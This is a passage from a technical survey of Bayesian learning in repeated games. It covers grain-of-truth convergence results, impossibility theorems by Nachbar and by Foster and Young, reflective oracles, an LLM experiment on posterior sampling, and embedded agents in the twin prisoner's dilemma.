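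The first step of the proof shows that predictions merge with the truth. Suppose an agent's prior gives probability w to its opponent's real policy. Whatever happens, the agent's belief then gives the observed course of play at least w times its true probability. Each bad prediction tends to lower this ratio, so there can't be too many of them. If dₜ is the total variation distance between the predicted and true probabilities of the opponent's action in round t, then

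E[ Σₜ 2dₜ² ] ≤ log(1/w)

If w is one in a million, the right-hand side is 13.8. Each prediction that is off by more than 0.1 uses up at least 0.02 of this amount, so on average at most about 690 rounds have such an error, even if the game never ends. The bound doesn't restrict when these rounds occur. A 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins extends the conclusion from the next action to the whole future course of play.

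At this point, every agent best responds to a belief that is nearly correct along the path of play. Kalai and Lehrer call this a subjective equilibrium, which closely resembles a self-confirming equilibrium.

The last step finds a Nash equilibrium with nearly the same play. It replaces each agent's off-path plans with the ones the other agent expects, as in the earlier argument about two-agent self-confirming equilibria. Neither agent can then gain noticeably by deviating. Discounting keeps the errors small, because mistaken predictions about the distant future hardly affect an agent's return.

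*Belief Learning*, a survey of this literature, stresses two limits on the conclusion. First, the equilibrium is one of the repeated game, and it need not repeat an equilibrium of the single round. When agents are patient, the repeated game usually has a very large set of equilibria, so the theorem does little to predict which one they reach. Second, only the course of play approaches equilibrium. The agents' policies may never form one, because their beliefs about situations that play never reaches can stay wrong forever.

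### Trigger strategies in the prisoner's dilemma

Kalai and Lehrer illustrate the theorem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent considers only one family of policies. Each policy in this family cooperates until some round T and defects from then on, but if the other agent defects earlier, the policy defects in every later round. The policy with T = ∞ is the usual trigger strategy, which never defects first.

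Suppose agent 1 assigns probability 1/2 to T = ∞, 1/4 to T = 1, 1/8 to T = 2, and so on. The rewards are those in the earlier table, where mutual cooperation gives each agent −1, mutual defection gives each −3, and a lone defector gets 0 while the other gets −5. With a discount factor of 0.9, defecting from the start has an expected return of −27.75, and cooperating until the other defects has an expected return of −20. Agent 1 therefore chooses T = ∞.

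If agent 2 has the same beliefs, it makes the same choice, and both cooperate forever. After n rounds of cooperation, the probability that each agent gives to the other's real policy is

P(T = ∞ | n rounds of cooperation) = 1 / (1 + 2⁻ⁿ)

This is 2/3 after one round, 0.97 after five and 0.999 after ten.

Suppose instead that agent 2 is 99 per cent sure that agent 1 will defect from round 11, and spreads the remaining 1 per cent over all the other possibilities. Its best response is to defect one round earlier, in round 10. The agents cooperate for nine rounds, and then agent 2 defects, an action to which agent 1 had given a probability of about 1 in 1,000. From round 11 on, both agents defect and expect defection, so their predictions are correct and play is in equilibrium. But agent 2 never discovers that agent 1 would have gone on cooperating. Counting from round 10, agent 2 earns −27,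 when it could have earned −10.

Both pairs meet the theorem's conditions. They end in different equilibria because they started with different beliefs, and learning did not correct the more harmful mistake.

### The conflict between learning and optimising

The example works because the best response to any belief about this family is also in the family. Each agent therefore chooses a policy the other considered possible. Larger families rarely have this property. A prior also can't give positive probability to every policy, because it can do so for only countably many, and even a game with two actions has uncountably many deterministic policies.

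Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe the task as finding a reasonably large class of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. (Their own solution uses reflective oracles, which the next section explains.)

Two papers by John Nachbar show why the task is hard. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that in many repeated games, if agents optimise against beliefs that are diverse in a certain sense, each will choose a policy that its opponent was certain it would not use. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised this to a conflict between three requirements on the policies that agents consider possible:

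- Learnability: if both agents use policies from these sets, each learns to predict the course of play.
- Richness: if a set contains a policy, it also contains certain variations on it. Sets defined by a complexity limit, such as all policies that remember at most k rounds or all policies that a computer program can carry out, meet this requirement.
- Consistency: each agent's set contains a best response to that agent's own belief.

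For a large class of two-agent discounted games in which both agents see all actions, no beliefs meet all three conditions. This is still true if the agents' responses only have to be approximately best, provided the approximation is close enough.

In matching pennies, suppose each agent is certain that the other shows Heads with a fixed probability in every round, and at first considers all values of that probability equally likely. After seeing h Heads in n rounds, it predicts Heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). This prediction would become accurate if the other agent did use a fixed probability. But each agent's best response is to show one side with certainty and switch when its predicted probability crosses one half, so neither agent behaves as the other assumes. The agents are carrying out fictitious play, and their actions are the ones in the earlier table. In round 22 of that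 table, agent 1 predicts Heads with probability 16/23, or about 0.70, and agent 2 then shows Tails ten times in a row.

A longer memory does not solve the problem. If each agent believes that the other remembers at most k rounds, its best response requires remembering more than k rounds.

The general argument uses what Nachbar calls an "evil twin". For any deterministic policy agent 1 might choose, richness guarantees that agent 2's set contains a policy whose actions are bad for agent 1 in almost every round. Learnability requires agent 1 to learn to predict this opponent. Once it does, it can see that its policy is a poor response, so the policy was not a best response in every situation agent 1 thought possible.

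*Belief Learning* cautions that this result concerns beliefs and does not rule out convergence. Versions of fictitious play converge in many games, even though the agents' policies lie outside the sets of policies they consider possible. Some priors also satisfy both learnability and consistency, and play then approaches equilibrium. But these priors must exclude policies that richness would include, so the agents' beliefs are partly coordinated before play begins, as they are with the trigger strategies above.

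### Accuracy only along the actual course of play

An evil twin often harms itself as well. In battle of the sexes, if agent 1 always goes to the opera, the twin always goes to the football, and neither agent ever earns anything. This would never happen if both agents were optimising and had learned to predict each other. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, therefore requires agents to learn to predict only the course of play that their own near-best responses produce, which is a weaker requirement than Nachbar's. Norman proves that if each agent's policy is a near-best response to its belief throughout, and each agent learns to predict the resulting play, then play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium.

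The weaker requirement rescues some games from Nachbar's result but not others. Three numbers show which, each calculated for a single round:

- The pure guarantee is the most an agent can be sure of earning with a deterministic action, whatever the other agent does.
- The best-reply guarantee is the same, except that the other agent must best respond to the action.
- The minmax value is the lowest return to which the other agent can hold it, if the agent best responds to the other's mixed policy.

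Nachbar's conflict arises when every agent's pure guarantee is below its minmax value. Under Norman's weaker requirement, the conflict persists when every agent's best-reply guarantee is below its minmax value. In each of the three games from the beginning, these values are the same for both agents.

| Game | Pure guarantee | Best-reply guarantee | Minmax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
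| Battle of the sexes | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −3 | −3 | −3 |

In matching pennies, an agent that shows a predictable side can lose every round, so its pure guarantee is 0. The opponent that beats it is also best responding, so the best-reply guarantee is 0 too. Norman calls such an opponent an "evil genius" because it harms the agent by optimising. An opponent that mixes evenly can hold the agent to 0.5, and no mix can force it lower. Both guarantees are below 0.5, so Norman's weaker requirement doesn't help.

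In battle of the sexes, the pure guarantee is below the minmax value of 2/3, so Nachbar's result applies. Norman's inequality fails, however, because agent 1 earns 2, more than the minmax value, if it goes to the opera and agent 2 best responds. In the prisoner's dilemma, even Nachbar's inequality fails, because an agent that defects gets at least −3.

The proof for games like matching pennies compares two bounds on what an agent expects to earn. An agent that has learned to predict an evil genius expects to earn at most its best-reply guarantee. An optimising agent expects to earn at least about its minmax value on average. These can't both be true if the best-reply guarantee is smaller than the minmax value. Norman proves this for sufficiently impatient agents. He also shows that Nachbar's conflict persists for any degree of patience if every near-best response keeps all actions possible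 at all times.

Norman gives a positive result for coordination games in which both agents have the same actions and the equilibria are exactly the matching pairs. Each agent starts with a uniform prior over all policies that remember at most a known number of rounds. If that number is large enough, each agent has a near-best response that randomises until the actions match and then keeps repeating the matching action. If both agents choose evenly between two actions, the chance that they haven't matched after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. Once they match, the data fit their beliefs, and they have no reason to change. However, the proof shows only that these near-best responses exist, not that agents will choose them over others they may have to the same belief.

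### Rational play that nobody can predict

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, found a problem in games like matching pennies that is harder to avoid. Their result holds for any priors, even if the agents don't use Bayes' rule.

In one example, two people play matching pennies every day for prizes. If both show Heads, player B buys player A an ice cream cone, and if both show Tails, B buys A a milkshake. When the coins differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips, depending on who showed Heads. Each player knows how much they value each prize but not how much the other player does.

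Suppose both players care only about today's prize and predict each other well. At least one of them must then randomise which side to choose, for the same reason that matching pennies has no equilibrium in deterministic policies.

A rational player randomises only when its two actions have exactly the same expected payoff, and this almost never happens. Suppose that in our version of matching pennies, agent 1 earns v instead of 1 when both coins show Heads. If it predicts Heads from agent 2 with probability q, it earns vq from Heads and 1 − q from Tails, which are equal only if

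q = 1 / (1 + v)

An agent that predicts by counting, as above, always gets a fraction such as 16/23. If v is drawn at random from a continuous range, 1/(1 + v) is irrational with probability 1, so the prediction never equals it. Other learning rules have the same problem. Only finitely many histories are possible by any given round, so a rule can produce only finitely many predictions by then, while v can take infinitely many values. At least one player therefore predicts badly in every round.

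Foster and Young's theorem extends this to players who care about the future. It assumes the following:

- The underlying game is a two-agent zero-sum game, and all its equilibria give every action positive probability.
- Each payoff includes a small random amount from a continuous distribution. The amounts never change, and each agent sees only its own payoffs.
- Both agents best respond exactly to their predictions, with any discount factors below 1.
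- The agents base their predictions only on the actions they have observed.

If the random amounts are small enough, with probability 1 at least one agent never learns to predict the other, and play does not approach a Nash equilibrium. An agent "learns to predict" the other if the average squared error of its predictions goes to zero, which allows occasional mistakes.

The proof is harder for patient agents because they could settle into a predictable pattern sustained by threats. Foster and Young rule this out by showing that if both agents predicted well, neither could expect to earn much more than zero, since the game is almost zero-sum. An agent that could foresee its opponent's next action would expect to earn more than that by exploiting this knowledge. Both agents would therefore have to randomise for many rounds in a row, which would again require payoffs that have probability zero.

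This does not contradict Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. An agent's real policy depends on its payoffs, which come from a continuous range, so the other agent's prior may give that policy no weight. *Belief Learning* points out that the continuous range matters because, if the exact payoffs of matching pennies had positive probability and agents with those payoffs learned to predict play, their policies would have to approach even mixing.

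An outside observer may notice nothing wrong, because the overall frequencies of Heads and Tails can still approach the equilibrium, as they do under fictitious play.

The argument also relies on exact optimisation, since an agent that mixes whenever its options are nearly equal doesn't need to be exactly indifferent. According to Norman, Noguchi (2015) constructed priors that lead to approximate Nash play after such random changes to the payoffs of any finite game, provided that the agents respond smoothly. Noguchi chose these priors to allow for opponents who search for beliefs at random and test them. Smoothness makes learning possible in games like matching pennies, but the agents still have to start with suitable beliefs.

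### Language models that sample their beliefs

Large language models rarely optimise exactly, because they sample their outputs from a probability distribution. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) adapts the theory to such agents. Kang's agent draws one possible opponent policy at random, with the probabilities its belief assigns, and plays a best response to that policy rather than to its whole belief.

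When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Kang shows that this costs the agent at most

D = 1 − Σ p(g)²

where p(g) is the probability that its belief gives to opponent policy g. D is the probability that two independent draws from the belief would differ. To see why it limits the loss, think of one draw as the policy that the agent responds to and the other as the opponent it meets. If they agree, the response is optimal, and if they differ, the agent loses at most 1. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of one policy and gives 10 per cent to another loses at most 0.18. At 99 and 1 per cent, it loses at most about 0.02. As an agent becomes more certain, sampling therefore approaches best responding. Uncertainty between policies that pose the same decision problem from that point on doesn't matter, because the same responses are best against each of them.

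Kang's convergence theorem for these agents has four conditions:

- The game is not one of those that Norman's inequality excludes, such as matching pennies.
- Each agent considers a finite list of policies and gives positive probability to the one its opponent really uses.
- Each agent eventually becomes nearly certain of that policy, or of policies that are equivalent to it for the agent's own decisions.
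- Each agent carries out the plan it has selected.

For any chosen ε, play then eventually comes within ε of the play of an ε-Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. The theorem assumes a grain of truth without showing how to obtain one. Because the opponent also draws policies at random and responds to them, the list must contain a policy that matches this whole procedure, and a short list of simple policies may not contain one.

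Kang tested the method with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model. Two copies of the model played each other in five repeated games: battle of the sexes, a prisoner's dilemma, a game of price promotions between two firms, a game between a helper and a recipient who can work or shirk, and a game between a seller who chooses a product's quality and a buyer who may refuse it. Kang ran each method 20 times per game. Each run lasted at least 200 rounds, after which it continued with probability 0.75 per round.

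Kang compared posterior sampling with two simpler methods. In one, the model output its action directly, with its usual reasoning switched off. In the other, it first predicted the opponent's next action and then responded to that prediction. The scores cover rounds 190 to 200.

One measure counts a round as a success if the two actions form an equilibrium of the single round or belong to a chosen cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. All three methods scored 100 per cent in every game, except that direct answers scored 0 in the game about product quality. The measure is easy to satisfy, however. In each of the four games with two actions per agent, two of the four possible outcomes count as successes, so agents that acted at random would score about 50 per cent.

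Kang then described a cooperative policy in the prompt and told the model to expect its opponent to follow it. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the policy cooperates and answers an unprovoked defection with three rounds of defection. The table gives the percentage of late rounds in which both players' actions matched the specified path. In the last three columns, the model had to learn the payoffs from noisy rewards.

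| Game | Sampling | Both simpler methods | Sampling, payoffs unknown | Direct answer, payoffs unknown | Predict first, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 100.0 | 0.0 | 78.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 99.5 | 0.0 | 72.7 | 0.0 | 15.0 |
| Promotions | 100.0 | 0.0 | 75.9 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| Helper and recipient | 99.5 | 0.0 | 79.1 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Product quality | 100.0 | 0.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

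A score of 99.5 per cent means that one round out of 220 departed from the path. The very large difference between the methods fits Kang's argument that predicting only the next action isn't enough to sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards.

The experiment is a weaker test of whether agents can learn consistent beliefs. The prompt told both copies which policy to expect, so they began with much of the coordination that the theory is supposed to explain. Kang therefore says the result shows that the model can follow a given path once it has favourable beliefs. Because the agents were copies of one model with matching instructions, the results also provide little evidence about agents from different developers, whose lists of possible policies might not include one another's.

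The sampling method also used a separate planning procedure. The model only had to name a policy for its opponent, and the procedure then simulated how several candidate policies would do against that policy and picked the best. Some of the advantage over the simpler methods may therefore come from this planning step rather than the model's reasoning.

Matching the right actions also doesn't show that the agents are in equilibrium. In Kang's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 per round, mutual defection gives 0, and a lone defector gets 5. Two agents that cooperated unconditionally would score 100 per cent, yet either could gain 2 in every round by defecting. If the agents would really retaliate for three rounds, a defector would gain 2 once and then lose 9. The late rounds contain almost no defections, so they don't show whether the agents would retaliate. A tester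 could find out by replacing one copy with an agent that defects and watching how the other responds.

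## Agents whose predictions include themselves

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires a grain of truth, so if all agents best respond to their beliefs, the set of policies they consider possible must contain the best responses to beliefs about that set. The trigger strategies in the previous section form such a set, but it is very small, and after adding a single natural policy, it may no longer contain the agents' best responses. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) give tit-for-tat as an example of such a policy in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*.

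Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* why adding the missing policies afterwards doesn't help. Suppose agent 1's best response is missing from the policies that agent 2 considers. Adding it changes agent 2's belief and possibly agent 2's best response, which may now be missing from the policies that agent 1 considers. Adding that one may change agent 1's best response again, and so on, so the set of policies has to be complete from the start.

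### Programs that simulate each other

Even the set of all computer programs is not large enough for agents that predict each other by simulation. Suppose each of two programs has the other's code and runs it to find out what the other will do. Program 1 then simulates program 2, which simulates program 1, and so on, so neither ever acts. Limiting the depth of the simulation makes the programs finish, but it gives a level-k model, in which agents are wrong about others at their own level.

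The same difficulty affects AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a program can generate (in a slightly extended sense), gives simpler environments more prior probability, and acts optimally under the resulting belief. None of these programs can compute AIXI's own behaviour, so AIXI doesn't consider any environment that contains a second AIXI. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and two agents can't each be more powerful than the other.

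### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions which programs may be unable to settle by themselves. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can query the same oracle. Each query names a program, an input and a probability p, and asks whether the program outputs 1 on that input with probability above p. The oracle follows three rules:

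- If the probability is above p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer, or pick one at random.

The last rule prevents contradictions. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then contradict the answer by outputting 0 for yes and 1 for no. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

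- If a is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The oracle must then always answer yes, which would make a equal to 1.
- If a is above 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability below 1/2. The oracle must then always answer no, which would make a equal to 0.
- If a is 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is free to answer at random.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query yes with probability one half.

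Queries can also replace the endless simulations. In matching pennies, program 1 can query whether program 2 shows Heads with probability above 1/2, then show Heads if the answer is yes and Tails if no. Program 2 can make the same query about program 1 and show the opposite side. Each program finishes after one query. If program 2 showed Heads more than half the time, program 1 would always show Heads, so program 2 would always show Tails, which is a contradiction. Showing Heads less than half the time fails in the same way, and so does any uneven mixture by program 1. The only consistent answers are therefore random ones that lead each program to show Heads half the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium.

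More capable agents can find out any probability by repeated halving. They ask whether it is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and after ten queries they know it to within about 0.001. Choosing the better of two actions takes one more trick, because no estimate of finite precision can reveal an exact tie. Wyeth and colleagues have the agent write a program that outputs 1 with probability

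(1 + V(a) − V(b)) / 2

where V(a) and V(b) are the values of the two actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action a is better. The agent asks the oracle whether it is, and takes a if the answer is yes and b if it is no. In a tie, the oracle's random answer makes the choice, with whatever probabilities keep all the agents' predictions consistent. Agents that have no reason of their own to randomise can therefore still play a mixed equilibrium.

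### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues studied the class of all policies that programs with access to one reflective oracle can carry out. When a program never finishes on an input, the oracle assigns the missing probability to one of the possible outputs. The class contains every computable policy. It also contains an optimal policy for each of a wide range of priors over the class itself, including priors that favour simple programs. Because programs can be numbered, a prior can give every policy in the class positive probability.

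The 2016 paper focused on games whose rules the agents don't know. Wyeth and colleagues say it did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns known repeated games, and they supply one. If all agents use the same oracle and each starts with a prior that covers the whole class, then for every ε their play eventually comes within ε of the play of an ε-Nash equilibrium. In repeated matching pennies, agents that care little about the future end up showing each side about half the time.

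Nachbar's impossibility result does not apply because the class fails one of its conditions. For every random policy, the class must contain a deterministic policy that takes only actions to which the random policy gives some minimum probability. Wyeth and colleagues construct a policy for which the class contains no such deterministic policy. They number all the programs, and in round t their policy takes the action that program t is less likely to take. Every deterministic policy in the class is program t for some t, so in round t it takes an action that the constructed policy avoids. Foster and Young's result does not apply either, because it draws payoffs from a continuous range, and programs can compute only countably many of them.

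Unknown games are harder because an agent that acts optimally under its beliefs may wrongly think an action is disastrous, never try it, and never learn that it is safe. For these games, both papers therefore use Thompson sampling, whose random draws make the agent explore. This resembles the sampling in Kang's method, except that the agent draws a hypothesis about its whole environment and keeps to it for a while before drawing again.

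If all agents do this, then in any computable game and for every ε, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of a best response to the others tends to 1. The agents don't need to know the rules, or even that other agents exist. This result is stronger than the one for known repeated games, because it applies to the policies themselves and not only to the play they produce. However, it only covers how well each policy does from the current situation onwards, and exploration may already have done irreversible damage. Meulemans and colleagues point out that if an agent can no longer affect anything, every policy is optimal for it.

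### Why this is not yet a practical algorithm

Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and the policies in these theorems can then be limit-computable too. A quantity is limit-computable if some program produces a series of guesses that converges to the right value, but nobody can tell how good the current guess is. For example, a program can guess whether another program will ever finish by running it and guessing "no" until it finishes, then "yes". The guess is right in the long run, but a "no" might change at any moment. By contrast, a program can calculate a computable number such as π to any requested precision and report when it has done so.

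Leike and colleagues approximate an oracle by searching through finite tables of answers. The table at stage k covers the first k queries, with each answer probability rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. The search checks a table by running the programs in those queries for k steps. A table that passes may fail later, when the programs run for longer, and the search must then change earlier answers. Stage 10 has about 10³⁰ possible tables.

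Another problem is that the agents must share an oracle. In battle of the sexes, suppose each agent queries its oracle to find out whether the other is likely enough to be at the opera to make going there worthwhile. One reflective oracle sends both agents to the opera, and another sends both to the football. Agents with different oracles could end up at different events, just like agents from separate training runs. Giving every agent the same oracle avoids this by fixing the equilibrium in advance. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify, although they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture.

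*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a more recent agent, AIQI, which does not use a model of the environment but still needs a grain of truth. For each available action, AIQI predicts only its own return, which is the reward it will collect over the next H steps. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return and sometimes takes a random one. It learns from the returns that followed its past actions, and it knows each return only H steps after the action.

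Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI eventually comes within any chosen ε of optimal behaviour. The theorem assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true distribution of its returns. That distribution depends on the agent's policy, which depends on its predictions, so the agent has to predict its own behaviour even when there are no other agents. A reflective oracle can satisfy this assumption, but then AIQI has the same practical limits as the earlier agents.

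### Agents that predict their own actions

Most of the agents described so far predict the rest of the world and treat their own policy as separate and free to set. Meulemans and colleagues study "embedded" agents, which also predict their own actions. An embedded agent assigns probabilities to universes, each of which is a complete hypothesis about how the agent will act and how everything around it will behave. The agent updates these probabilities using both its own actions and its observations.

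In a repeated game where everyone sees all past actions, agent i predicts the others' next actions as follows:

P(a₋ᵢ | h, aᵢ) = Σ over λ of w(λ | h, aᵢ) · λ(a₋ᵢ | h)

Here h is the history, λ is a universe, and w is the weight the agent gives to that universe after taking action aᵢ. Within each universe, the agents choose independently, so the action has no effect on what the others do in that round. But the action is more likely in some universes than in others, so taking it shifts the weights, which changes the prediction.

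Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma with these rewards:

| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose an agent thinks with probability α that its opponent is an exact copy of itself. Otherwise, it thinks that the two of them are independent draws from a population of deterministic policies, a share c of which cooperate in this round. If the agent cooperates, it expects its opponent to cooperate with probability α + (1 − α)c. If it defects, it expects cooperation with probability only (1 − α)c. Its expected rewards are therefore

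Cooperate: 2α + 2(1 − α)c

Defect: 1 + 2(1 − α)c

Cooperating is better exactly when α is above 1/2, whatever the value of c.

Copies that start with a lower α may still come to cooperate if they play repeatedly, even if they care only about the current round. Suppose α starts at 0.1, and the agents believe that 5 per cent of the population would defect forever against a defector. They expect half of the rest to cooperate for the first time in round 1, half of the remainder in round 2, and so on. Both agents defect at first. Their actions always match because they are copies. Independent agents would be less likely to keep matching, so the probability each agent assigns to facing a copy rises to 0.17, 0.28, 0.40 and, after four rounds, just over 0.50. Both cooperate from round 5 on. If α had started at 0.04, it would never have risen above 0.46, and they would have defected forever.

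A single mismatch would prove that the opponent is not a copy, and such an agent would go back to defecting. An opponent that imitates a copy and then defects can therefore exploit the agent for only one round.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Now suppose that two copies play a single round and know that they are copies. Meulemans and colleagues describe the outcome as a subjective embedded equilibrium, which has two conditions:

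- Each agent's policy is a best response to its own predictions, and these may give different actions for the others depending on what the agent does.
- Each agent's predictions about itself and the others agree with what actually happens.

When an agent is certain that it will cooperate, Bayes' rule does not determine what it should expect if it defects. The same problem arose with the small bet that nobody makes in equilibrium, and the solution is similar. Suppose each agent believes that both will defect with a small probability δ and that otherwise both will cooperate. If it defects, it is then certain that the other will defect too, however small δ is. Meulemans and colleagues let δ shrink to zero and keep this expectation.

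Each agent now expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so both cooperate. Each predicted that both would cooperate, so their predictions about what happens are correct. But the outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, because if one agent's policy stays fixed at cooperation, the other can earn 3 by defecting. Each agent could gain 1 this way, so NashConv is 2.

In both equilibrium concepts, the agents correctly predict what the others do. The concepts differ only in what an agent should expect if it acted differently. Nash equilibrium holds the other agent's policy fixed, whereas an embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other's choice, so its prediction changes with the action it considers. COLA's consistent learners can miss Nash equilibrium for a related reason, but they expect the other agent to actually react in its next update, while embedded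 agents move at the same time and cannot react to each other.

### Evidence and causes

Philosophers disagree about what a rational agent should do against a copy of itself. According to causal decision theory, it should take the action with the best effects. Its choice doesn't affect the copy's choice, and defecting earns 1 more whether the copy cooperates or defects, so it should defect. Nash equilibrium also compares an agent's actions while holding the other agent's choice fixed. According to evidential decision theory, the agent should take the action that it would expect the best outcome from if it learned it had taken it. Two copies of a deterministic program in the same situation must choose the same action, so one can't earn 3 while the other earns nothing. The agent would expect 2 if it learned it had cooperated and 1 if it learned it had defected, so it should cooperate.

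Causal theorists object that this confuses a sign with a cause. Suppose a gene causes both heart disease and a taste for coffee, and coffee itself is harmless. Declining a cup would be evidence of not having the gene, but it wouldn't prevent the disease, so a coffee drinker has no reason to abstain. Many evidential theorists agree but deny that their theory recommends abstaining, because the drinker already notices the craving and learns nothing more about the gene from choosing whether to drink. An agent facing its twin has no such advance evidence, because it can learn what their shared program will do only by finishing its own decision.

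Evidential theorists also point out that pairs of agents that follow evidential advice earn 2 each, while pairs that follow causal advice earn 1 each. Causal theorists reply that each cooperating agent could still have earned 1 more by defecting, given what its copy did.

Meulemans and colleagues favor evidential reasoning because it allows new forms of cooperation and because it matches how current sequence models work, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. The first is a reason to want such agents, but it doesn't show that they reason correctly. A causal version of the embedded agent is also possible. It updates its beliefs about universes on its observations but not on its own actions, so considering defection doesn't change its prediction of the other agent.

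For a developer, the right test depends on whether one agent can change without the other. If a company runs both copies and always updates them together, the realistic alternative to mutual cooperation is mutual defection. If an outsider can train a new opponent against one of the copies, the opponent can defect and earn 3. The right test then is to hold the cooperating policy fixed, and the opponent's extra reward is the gain that NashConv counts.

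### When the two kinds of equilibrium coincide

Meulemans and colleagues call an agent's beliefs "decoupled" when its own action gives it no information about the others' actions. In a repeated game where everyone sees all actions, a subjective embedded equilibrium with decoupled beliefs has the same course of play as some Nash equilibrium. Embedded agents with decoupled priors and a grain of truth therefore approach Nash play, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. With coupled priors, they still approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, but that equilibrium may resemble cooperation between twins.

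Priors that favour simple hypotheses are always coupled. Suppose describing an agent takes 1,000 bits. A universe with two unrelated such agents takes about 2,000 bits to describe, but a universe with two copies takes little more than 1,000. If each additional bit halves the prior probability, the hypothesis of two copies starts with an advantage of roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1. Evidence can still overturn this, since one mismatched action rules out identical deterministic agents.

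Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to whole universes so that embedded agents have a grain of truth. They also construct an oracle that answers questions about the agents' overall prediction instead of individual programs. The new oracle leaves out programs that never finish, whereas a reflective oracle assigns them arbitrary outputs. However, it requires all agents to share one prior and limits how many questions each can ask per action, so each agent can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

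If agents don't know the rules of the game, the distinction between the two kinds of subjective equilibrium disappears. An ordinary Bayesian agent can then believe that the environment copies its action, and therefore that cooperating causes the other agent to cooperate. Two such agents can settle on mutual cooperation just as embedded twins do, and nothing they observe contradicts their false belief. This outcome is a subjective equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

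Meulemans and colleagues prove that in this general setting any combination of deterministic policies can be a subjective equilibrium of either kind. Each agent only has to believe that departing from its policy would lead to terrible rewards, because it then never departs and never finds out whether the belief is true. Embedded agents can also form such a belief by taking the departure itself as evidence that they live in a universe with low rewards. Thompson sampling lets ordinary agents escape such beliefs, but Meulemans and colleagues leave adapting it to embedded agents for future work.
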